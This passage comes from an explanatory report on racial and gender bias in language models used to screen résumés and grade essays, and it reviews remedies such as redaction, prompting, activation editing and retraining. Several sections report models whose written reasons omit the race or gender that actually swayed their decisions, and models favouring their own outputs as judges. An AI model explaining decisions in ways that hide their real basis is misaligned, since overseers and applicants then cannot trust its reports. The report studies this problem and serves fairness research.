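Many of the proxies are also evidence that someone can do the job, so deleting them as well would remove information employers need, such as whether a warehouse applicant can drive a forklift. In Parasurama and Sedoc's data, "forklift" and "sergeant" were among the words that most suggested a man, and "receptionist" and "preschool" were among those that most suggested a woman.

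Deleting a proxy can also hurt the applicant it was meant to protect. If a program removes "maternity leave" from a résumé but leaves the dates, the résumé has an unexplained gap of a year. If it removes the presidency of a Malay cultural society, the résumé loses the only evidence that the applicant has run an organisation.

A sensible compromise is to choose what to redact for each job. An employer can delete hobbies when hiring an accountant and keep languages when hiring someone to serve customers. It can also have one model extract only the facts the job requires and let a second step judge them. Both approaches discard some evidence, and even a bare list of past jobs reveals something about the applicant.

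An employer can measure how much its redacted résumés still reveal about applicants. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) does this for German résumés by training a simple program to predict gender and ethnicity from the remaining words. An employer with too few résumés for that could ask a chatbot to guess, as Tan, Khoo and colleagues did. But a model that can guess an applicant's gender doesn't necessarily use it when scoring, so the employer has to test the scores for bias too.

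That second test can show bias against a group where there is none. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of nine open-weight models and 620 résumés, found that forcing the models to choose between two candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths guideline. This was caused by the question format and candidate order, not bias against a group. The Singapore experiment is less prone to this error because it allowed ties, ran both orders and also scored each résumé alone.

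A school can't delete an essay's phrasing as it would a name, but it could have a program correct the grammar first if it wants to grade only the argument. The corrections might also make a muddled argument clearer, which would help some students more than others.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort and removes no evidence. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites two early studies, by Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Veldanda and colleagues (2023), in which simple instructions against discrimination were enough to deal with race and gender bias. Tamkin and colleagues used one-paragraph scenarios written by a language model, while Veldanda and colleagues changed the names on real résumés.

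Karvonen and Marks first confirmed that result. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning, from Tamkin and colleagues, not to discriminate either against disadvantaged groups or in their favour
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements
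- several paragraphs on fair hiring, which warned that a model might favour one group with good intentions

With this simple prompt, the race gap was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models they tested.

They then made the prompt more realistic by adding the name Meta, three office locations and a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The study's largest average gap was 12 points, but some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15.

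The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted a possible cause, the passages in Meta's text about people from all backgrounds. They also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The bias also appeared without names. In another test, the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The open-weight models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory, even though the prompt still warned against bias.

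#### The "top 10%" rule

Some results depended on unexpected combinations of prompt details. The gap with Meta's description disappeared when the commercial models had to give a brief reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

*Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, an online post by one of the study's researchers, reports that this rule commonly raised gaps from around 2 points to 10. He writes that he has no strong guess why. Part of the reason may be that a stricter standard puts more applicants near the cutoff, where a small preference can change the decision.

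Mistral's published acceptance rates allow a rough estimate of how much the stricter standard widens the gap. It accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. Suppose its underlying ratings of candidates follow a bell curve, and a name shifts them by the same small amount under both prompts. The gap in acceptance rates is then proportional to the height of the curve at the cutoff, which is about 1.8 times greater at 40% than at 87%. A 2-point gap would grow to about 3.6 points, so the stricter standard can't explain most of the rise from 2 points to 11.

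The prompts were still unrealistic because they described the company at length but included almost nothing about what the job required, as the researcher conceded when a reader of the post pointed it out. A model given a real list of requirements has less room to weigh other considerations. Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment shows that these instructions weren't enough to prevent bias, but not whether they reduced it.

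#### Reasons that leave out race and gender

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks checked them with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender there either.

In one case, the model was given the same résumé from a military IT specialist under two names. It accepted Tamika Williams, describing her skills as transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Either explanation would sound reasonable to a recruiter who had not read the other.

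### Results on newer models

No one seems to have published a full repeat of this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), used the same collection of résumés with seven models, mostly from 2025, all of which reasoned before answering. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations, by 3 to 5 points, and they usually didn't give gender or race as a reason. The study confirms the direction of the bias, but it didn't compare different anti-bias instructions, so it provides little evidence about how well they reduce it.

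It also found that models differ in how openly they discuss identity. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to say it was irrelevant. Reading a model's reasons may therefore reveal some bias in one model and almost none in another.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested an instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which dates from 2026. The instruction, written in Japanese, told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average advantage for women's names fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval is consistent with a reduction of up to about two fifths, so the instruction may have helped a little. It didn't remove the gap, which remained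 statistically significant in all five models.

The best contrary evidence is *Minimal But Conditional*, which found very little race and gender bias in three current models, even with "culture fit" language much like the company descriptions that produced biased results in 2025. Gaps of 12 points are probably not typical of current models. But a small gap may come from the model's training rather than the employer's instruction, and the employer can't tell which without testing the prompt with and without the instruction.

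The wording of an instruction can also make bias worse. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) told models from 2023 and early 2024 to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The models already favoured women when deciding whom to hire, and this instruction didn't consistently reduce the gap. It could reasonably mean either that the models should be fair or that they should hire more women.

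Instructions have had mixed results with other biases too. They reduced models' preference for their own writing, but in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, models marked essays down for slang despite instructions to ignore it.

### Where an instruction may be enough

The main objection to instructions is that they don't carry over from one context to another, but an employer with a fixed prompt, a stable model and a few kinds of job doesn't need them to. It can run a name-swap test on its own prompt with several different instructions, keep the one that works best, and confirm the result on new résumés. If the gap is negligible there, the employer can use that instruction even if it fails in other prompts, such as one for Meta.

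Such an employer can also leave the description of the company's culture out of the prompt. It is little help in judging whether someone can administer a network, and adding one brought back the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. The employer can also ask the model for a score and let ordinary software select the top 10%, instead of telling the model to accept only that share. Nobody has shown that these changes remove the bias, but they take away two things that seem to cause it, without losing any evidence about the applicants.

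An instruction can also be more precise than "do not discriminate". If a test shows that a grader marks answers down for missing articles, the rubric can state that grammar doesn't count and give an example of an ungrammatical answer that deserves full marks. The school still has to measure whether this works.

### Asking for reasons

Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested whether a model is fairer when it has to justify its judgments. They ran every comparison and every score twice, once asking for only the result and once asking for two or three sentences of reasons first.

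| | Without reasons | With reasons | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison: gap between best and worst groups | 0.065 | 0.072 | 9 of 18 |
| Direct comparison: distance from ideal | 0.201 | 0.222 | 12 of 18 |
| Separate scores: gap between best and worst groups | 0.063 | 0.072 | 10 of 18 |
| Separate scores: distance from ideal | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 of 18 |

The "distance from ideal" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the added lines mattered, whichever group they suggested. In direct comparisons, a résumé with the lines should win half the time, and a distance of 0.201 means that its win rate was about 10 percentage points away from 50%. In separate scoring, all 41 résumés for a job should tie for the top score, but the average group had a résumé with the top score for only 30% of the jobs, and for 24% when the models gave reasons. Requiring a tie is a very strict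 standard, because a difference of one point out of 100 breaks it.

All four averages got worse, but this isn't good evidence that asking for reasons increases bias. About as many models improved as got worse on three of the four measures, and even 12 out of 18 could easily happen by chance. The confidence intervals also overlap. The figures support only the study's own conclusion, that asking for reasons isn't a reliable remedy.

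Other results are just as mixed. Asking for reasons removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings but not in another. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that reasoning may explain why their gaps were smaller than those in the earlier study. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment, asking for reasons had no consistent effect on gender gaps, but it made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire any candidate. An employer who adds this request to a working prompt may therefore need a new cutoff.

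Many current models reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to, so the question of whether to ask for reasoning is partly out of date. Written reasons are useful for finding plain mistakes, such as a qualification the model overlooked, but they are a poor way to check for bias.

### Adjusting the scores

Calibration can correct a scale that is wrong for everyone. It can't correct an error that affects only one group, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a grader's score for an essay is:

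S = H + a + b

If a model gives an essay a score of H + a + b, H is the score the essay deserves, a is an error that all students share, and b is an extra error for the student's group. Subtracting the same number c from every score changes the error to a + b − c, but the difference between two groups' errors is still the difference between their values of b.

Suppose a grader scores second-language writers 0.6 points too low and everyone else 0.2 points too low. If a quarter of the students are second-language writers, scores are 0.3 points too low on average, so the school adds 0.3 to every score. This corrects the average, but second-language writers still score 0.3 points too low and the others now score 0.1 too high, so the gap between the groups is still 0.4 points.

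Stretching a compressed scale has a more complicated effect. If the gap comes only from compression, stretching removes it. If there is also a real penalty, stretching makes it larger. Suppose a grader halves every essay's distance from 3 and also takes 0.4 points off second-language writing:

S = 3 + 0.5 × (H − 3) − 0.4

Doubling each score's distance from 3 undoes the compression. A second-language writer's score becomes 3 + 2 × (S − 3) = H − 0.8, so the penalty doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 points. All other students get the right score.

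#### A separate correction for each group

The school could instead add 0.6 to second-language writers' scores and 0.2 to everyone else's. This works on average, but the school needs to know each student's group and have enough human-scored essays from each group to measure the errors. The human scores also have to be fair, or the correction will copy the raters' bias.

Even then, the correction is right only for the group as a whole. If the grader marks down missing articles, a second-language writer who never leaves one out gets 0.4 points more than a native speaker for no reason, and one who leaves out many still scores too low. It would be better to add points back for each missing article, whoever wrote the essay. But the school would have to know exactly what the grader penalises, and if the correction were slightly too large, students could gain by making mistakes.

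US employers also face a legal obstacle, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before the ban, public employment offices converted applicants' results on a government aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so two people of different races who gave the same answers could get different scores.

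The Act makes no exception for an employer that has measured an error in its own scorer. If an American employer found that its scorer favored women's names by 0.16 points, as in Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, it couldn't safely subtract 0.16 from every woman's score. A court might have to decide whether a chatbot's rating of a résumé counts as an employment-related test, but few employers will want to risk that lawsuit. Deleting the name from every application addresses the same problem and treats all applicants alike.

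Some systems reorder the list of candidates without changing their scores. Parasurama and Sedoc describe a method in LinkedIn's recruiting software that gives each list of search results a set balance of men and women. This method also requires data on gender, and it controls how many women appear but not which ones. If a model undervalues women who changed careers, the list can include the intended number of women but leave out the strongest female candidates.

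### Why these fixes are fragile

None of these remedies changes the model itself. In the text it reads, the same words are often evidence of both ability and identity, and instructions can't separate the two any better than redaction can. For example, a model can't give an applicant credit for leading a women's engineering society without reading that she led one. Telling it to credit her leadership and ignore her gender assumes that it has more control over its judgement than the experiments support.

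There are also too many contexts to test. An employer with ten kinds of job, five descriptions of its offices, three answer formats and four possible instructions has 600 combinations. If each needs about 4,550 pairs of résumés to detect a one-point gap, as in the example based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full test takes about 2.7 million pairs. In practice, employers test a few combinations and hope that the rest behave similarly, though they have little reason to expect this given Karvonen and Marks's results.

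A model can also be biased by attributes that nobody thought to mention. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications and suggest features that might influence a decision. A program then made two versions of each application, with and without the feature, and checked whether the decisions changed more often than chance would explain. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. In loan applications, two Gemma models favoured formal writing by 3 to 4 points when the financial details were the same.

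Deleting the name does not affect either of these, and an instruction about race and gender may not either. The search has a milder form of the same weakness, because it can find only what the language model suggests. It can also turn up preferences that an employer is happy to keep, so someone still has to decide which ones are unfair.

Finally, a fix that works for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. In Gao and colleagues' audit, a correction that exactly cancelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for White-named candidates would have widened GPT-4o mini's preference for Black-named ones from 0.61 points to about 2.7. This is only arithmetic, since Gao and colleagues didn't test any remedies. An employer can often keep using an old version for a while, but once the developer withdraws it, the employer has to rerun its tests on the new one and may need a different fix.

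## Editing or retraining the model

An operator that has a model's weights can retrain the model or alter its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a text. Both methods require suitable hardware and staff who can run the model. They also usually rule out the strongest models, whose developers keep the weights private. If the best commercial models grade more accurately than open-weight ones, as Rangel and Davalos's small test suggests, a school that switches to a model it can edit could lose more in accuracy than it gains in fairness.

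### How activation editing works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, and such a list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that correspond to race and gender, then removed the differences along them:

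1. They ran short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions through the model, in versions that differed in the person's race or gender. They averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that a few numbers that always vary a lot wouldn't dominate. Scaling the result to a length of 1 gave the direction u.
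3. They measured how far along u each group's average lay, and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they replaced each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

The term v·u is the position of v along the direction u, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

This example uses two numbers instead of thousands and leaves out the division by standard deviations. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for men and (−1, 1) for women. The difference is (4, 0), so u = (1, 0), and the midpoint is b = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. A man's résumé with v = (3, 1) gives v·u = 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. This is 2 more than b, so the edit subtracts 2 × (1, 0), leaving (1, 1). A woman's résumé at (−1, 1) also moves to (1, 1). The second number, which might reflect the applicant's experience, stays the same.

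A simpler edit sets the position along u to zero. In the example, that gives (0, 1), which is closer to the women's average than to the men's. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked for two of their models but made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers. Setting the position to the midpoint did less damage. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

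### Effects on screening

When the prompt described Meta's culture, race gaps reached 11 percentage points despite instructions against bias. The edit reduced the gaps in all four open-weight models to less than 1 point in most cases and always to less than 2.5. It also worked with General Motors' description and the rule to accept only the top 10%.

The edit also worked on résumés without names. Directions derived from the invented scenarios removed most of the models' preference for graduates of historically Black colleges. Unlike redaction, the edit did this without deleting the college from the résumé. The result suggests that the models were reacting to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

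To see what else the edit changed, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared the share of candidates each model accepted. The acceptance rates here are for the realistic prompts:

| Model | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
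| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Raising the less favoured race's rate to match the other's would add half the race gap to the average, or at most 5.5 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size in the same way would add another 5.5, for a total of at most 11. The edit must also have made this model more lenient, so an employer that edits a model this way should recheck its cutoff.

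Neither measure shows whether an edited model still picks the better applicant. A model could keep nearly all its general knowledge but become worse at comparing résumés. An employer can check this with pairs of unequal résumés like those Castleman and colleagues built.

### Edits that didn't carry over

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés, partly because an earlier edit had worked poorly outside the setting it was developed in. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had two small models make decisions about invented university and job applicants. They looked for a set of directions, rather than a single one, that together represented race. They copied the part of the activation along these directions from one applicant to another, and adjusted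 the set until the model's decision changed as it would if the names had been swapped.

For Gemma 2B, the best set had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. Replacing every applicant's race part with the average over all races reduced bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Deleting the race part reduced bias more in admissions, but it made the model reject every applicant in hiring.

The edit from the admissions task also reduced bias in the hiring task. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the university applicants as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The measured bias also fell, but only because a model that rejects nearly everyone can't treat races very differently. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation reduced bias about as much as averaging only the race part, so there was no benefit in finding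 the race part.

The better results of Karvonen and Marks may come from their larger models, from editing every layer instead of one, or from using a single direction. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same model, so an employer should test an edit on every prompt format it uses.

In a follow-up study, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave résumés from the same collection to three small models and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. They also built a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences a beginner might write. Moving activations along this direction raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and moving them the other way lowered it to 25%.

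An applicant's position along this direction varied with race and gender even though the hiring rates didn't. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that an unusual prompt or further training could turn such hidden differences into biased decisions. That is possible, but they didn't show it happening. The direction also isn't a dependable measure of expertise, since in Llama 3 8B rejected candidates often scored higher on it than accepted ones. They offer no method for removing the differences.

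### A separate direction for each known bias

Editing can also target biases unrelated to identity. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models score answers to test questions from 1 to 10, then added irrelevant details such as an academic-looking citation or a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In three open-weight models, each of the seven types of bias shifted the activations in its own direction. Adding that direction to the activations for an ordinary answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

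An operator therefore has to find each bias before removing it, and needs example texts with and without the feature. It also has to know when to subtract the direction, since the researchers applied the correction to answers they knew had lost points because of the added text. The activations may help with that. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, a simple program that used them predicted which answers would lose points with an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a program that used the text. A school could use such a program to choose which scores a teacher should check.

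*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a successful correction can hide new mistakes. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and three other models judged which was better. A reminder in the prompt about self-preference corrected none of the biased choices. Retraining on examples of better and worse choices corrected 49%, and three of the four edits tested corrected 97%.

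But two of those three edits also overturned 87% and 93% of the cases where Llama had rightly chosen its own summary. A rule that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would correct every biased choice and overturn every justified one, so these two edits did little more than reverse Llama's preference. The third overturned about half of the correct choices. Retraining overturned only 8% to 11%, which makes it more useful here even though it corrected a smaller share of the biased choices. The edits shifted every activation by a fixed amount, whereas the method for race and gender moves each one to a midpoint, so these results don't carry over directly to that method.

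#### What a straight line misses

An edit based on averages also misses differences between groups whose averages are the same. Suppose one of the numbers in an activation is 2 for half of the men, −2 for the other half, and 0 for all women. Both groups average 0, so the method finds no difference to remove, but squaring the number gives 4 for every man and 0 for every woman. Dividing by standard deviations, as in step 2, can also tilt u away from the line between the two averages, and the edit then leaves part of the difference between them in place.

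Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, propose a way to remove such hidden information. They train one network to convert each activation into a version that contains no information about gender, and a second to rebuild the original activation from that version and the person's gender. If the second network succeeds perfectly, the first has removed only the information about gender.

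Their proof assumes that gender is statistically independent of everything else in the text. Real résumés break this assumption, because men and women tend to have different jobs and hobbies. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when gender overlaps with other information, no method can erase gender and fully preserve the rest. Employers face the same problem when they redact résumés. The main test was also simpler than résumé screening, since a program only had to predict people's professions from short biographies.

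### What retraining can and can't change

Retraining on thousands of scored essays can teach a model how a group of raters treats an unusual argument or a missing article, even if nobody, including the raters, could explain it in a prompt. Ormerod and Kehat's small trained models agreed with human raters much more closely than any of the open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos prompted. Some developers retrain commercial models on a customer's examples without handing over the weights.

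A retrained model learns whatever patterns are in its examples, including unfair ones. In a case from 2018, Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from past applications to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Retraining on human scores doesn't ensure equal treatment either. Gayed's retrained essay scorer gave German speakers higher scores than Japanese speakers in the same human score band, though the width of the bands may explain much of the difference.

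Developers' own retraining can also have side effects. Castleman and colleagues and Gao and colleagues suspected that training against discrimination had made models favour Black and female applicants, but neither group examined the training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did so in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, comparing ten models with earlier versions from before their developers trained them to follow instructions and human norms. The models chose among invented candidates whose profiles stated their gender, race and any disability.

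This training increased the advantage for female and Black candidates about fivefold and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times. Across all the trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others.

The fivefold increase is less alarming than it sounds, because the earlier versions hardly responded to anything in the profiles. Training also made qualifications count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Relative to qualifications, race and gender gained only a little influence, and disability lost some.

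Wang and colleagues think disabled candidates fared worst because the training data covered them less. In the safety examples for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, material supporting equality for disabled people was 34% less common than material supporting gender equality and 40% less common than material supporting racial equality. This is only a correlation in one family of models, but it suggests that training against some prejudices won't necessarily reduce others.

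### Balancing the training data

In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a scorer on more answers by English learners reduces its bias. They used short answers from California's eighth-grade science test, which raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. For each of 21 questions, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four sets of answers of equal size, so that only the mix differed. English learners wrote about 15% of the first set (their natural share), half of the second, all of the third and none of the fourth.

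Six questions had about 30,000 answers from English learners, five had about 1,000 and ten had about 200. For each group of questions, the table shows the median amount by which English learners' average score fell below other students'. The last column gives the share of answers whose score matched the raters', for the ten questions with the least data.

| Source of the scores | Gap (30,000) | Gap (1,000) | Gap (200) | Accuracy (200) |
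|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | |
| Trained on the natural mix | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 76% |
| Trained on half English learners | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 76% |
| Trained on English learners only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Trained on no English learners | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 74% |

With 30,000 training answers, their mix hardly mattered. Even a scorer trained without any English learners' answers reproduced the raters' gap almost exactly. There were no significant differences for the middle group either, but the test could not have found any, because with five questions its p-value can't fall below 0.0625.

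With 200 answers, the balanced set narrowed the gap to 0.37 without lowering accuracy. Guo and colleagues treat this as a distortion and recommend training on the natural mix. They are right only if the raters' gap was fair. If the raters marked English learners down for their phrasing, 0.37 might be closer to the true gap. The scorers trained only on English learners' answers also had a narrower gap, but that result is easier to dismiss because they were wrong almost half the time. For at least one question their gap was exactly zero, as it would be if they gave every answer the same score.

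The accuracy figures cover all students together, and about 85% of them weren't English learners, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the scorers handled English learners' work. Science answers are also short and depend less on style than essays do.

When a school lacks essays from some groups, a language model can write more. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o imitate essays by Asian, Black, Hispanic and other minority students, then added the imitations to the training data of a small scoring model. The original scorer had overrated every group, including White students, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. After training with GPT-4's essays, its errors for all groups were between −0.02 and 0.05.

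Retraining didn't shrink the differences between groups, which were about 0.03 standard deviations before and 0.03 to 0.07 after, depending on which imitations the researchers used. The extra essays mainly corrected a scoring error common to all students, which a school could do by subtracting a constant. The imitations worked about as well when the model had guessed the student's ethnicity wrong, so the improvement probably didn't come from capturing each group's style.

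### Eightfold's trained screener

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) is the most direct comparison of a trained screener with general-purpose models. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, all employees of the hiring-software company Eightfold, tested Match Score, a screener the company sells, against nine general-purpose models. They used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, with names and contact details removed. They counted an application as successful if it led to an outcome such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job.

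| | Match Score | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.640 to 0.809 |
| Lowest impact ratio by gender | 0.933 | 0.850 to 0.997 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race and gender combined | 0.906 | 0.603 to 0.773 |

Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data, while the other models were only prompted, so its higher accuracy is plausible. But accuracy was measured against employers' decisions, not job performance. If recruiters could see the Match Score when they decided whom to interview, the comparison was also biased in its favor. The general-purpose models tested are now well out of date.

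The impact ratios are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4o's low ratio for race (0.774) compares its selection rate for Native American applicants (59.3%) with its rate for Asian applicants (76.6%). It selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.96. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose models are inherently biased, but they don't compare equally qualified applicants from different groups, so differences in qualifications could explain some of the gaps. The results are a good reason to consider a trained screener, but an employer should ask for an independent test on its own jobs before buying one.

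### Comparing the remedies

Prompting, editing and retraining differ most in what the operator needs before it can start:

| | Prompting | Activation editing | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any model | The weights | The weights, or a developer that retrains models for customers |
| Data | None to write the instruction, but many test documents to check it | Matched texts for each attribute, which a model can write | Hundreds or thousands of human-scored texts, with enough from each group |
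| Cost | Low, apart from testing | Technical staff and hardware to run the model | The same, plus human scoring and computing time for training |
| Unknown biases | A general warning may help slightly | Not covered | May shrink if the human scores don't share them, but new ones can appear |
| Durability | Can fail when the prompt or the model changes | Worked across prompts in one study but not in another; each new model needs new directions | Doesn't depend on one instruction, but each new model needs retraining |

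An operator with its own copy of a model can keep using it for as long as it likes, so a developer's update can't undo its edits or retraining. While it does, it misses out on newer models, and the models in these editing experiments are already old. The largest that Karvonen and Marks edited had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models have now.

Operators can also combine remedies. Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions against bias in their prompts when they edited the activations, so their best results come from using both. A testing company with thousands of scored essays could retrain a scorer and then edit out a remaining bias. Each step can change the cutoff or introduce new errors, so the company would have to repeat its accuracy and bias tests on the finished system.

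## Human review and legal responsibility

Because no remedy removes every bias, most employers also have a person check the model's output. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a résumé-writing site, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer notices the model's mistakes.

### Do reviewers catch a biased recommendation?

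Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 American adults from an online research panel. The participants weren't professional recruiters, though many had a little hiring experience. In each task, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview.

Two of the five candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth had a work history from a different occupation, and the researchers discarded the 15% of tasks in which a participant chose him. In the remaining tasks, participants chose three of the four similar candidates, so they had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

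Participants did the first task without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had set them. Neutral recommendations named one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased ones named only White or only non-White candidates. Moderately biased ones favored White candidates at the rate three embedding models had, or favored non-White candidates at that same rate.

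The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates, for eight well-paid jobs and eight badly paid ones.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, badly paid jobs | People, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
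| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, the participants' choices matched its choices so closely that the differences weren't statistically significant. When it was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time for the well-paid jobs.

The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers follow biased recommendations when candidates are close, but not that they would accept someone clearly worse. A reviewer also can't recognise this kind of bias from one job, because a fair program that picked two of the four candidates at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. The bias becomes visible only across many jobs, and a reviewer may see only a few.

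#### What reduced the effect

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They made less stereotyped choices, favouring Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was. The 13% also includes tasks without AI, so it is weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased recommendation.

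Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. When it recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant were mostly uninfluenced by severe bias that matched a common stereotype, but severe bias in the other direction did influence them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

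#### Recruiters at work

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that when recruiters on a real recruitment platform chose candidates from a database themselves, their lists were fairer by gender than lists from the matching software alone. It also found that more deliberation led to fairer lists. But approving a list that software has already made is a different task.

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. Most felt they alone made the hiring decisions. One said she didn't necessarily double-check the applicants her AI tool filtered out. Another used an AI agent that passed 15% of applicants. She moved them on to interviews "almost blindly", but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. A third said people very rarely went back to the transcript behind an AI summary of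 an interview.

The recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides. A person who reviews applications at the end can't easily correct a bias that entered this way, because they judge the applications by the biased guide. Some recruiters had come to distrust polished applications and relied more on gut feeling and "culture fit", which can introduce other biases. The interviews with recruiters can't show whether any of this changed who got a job.

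#### Teachers who review machine grades

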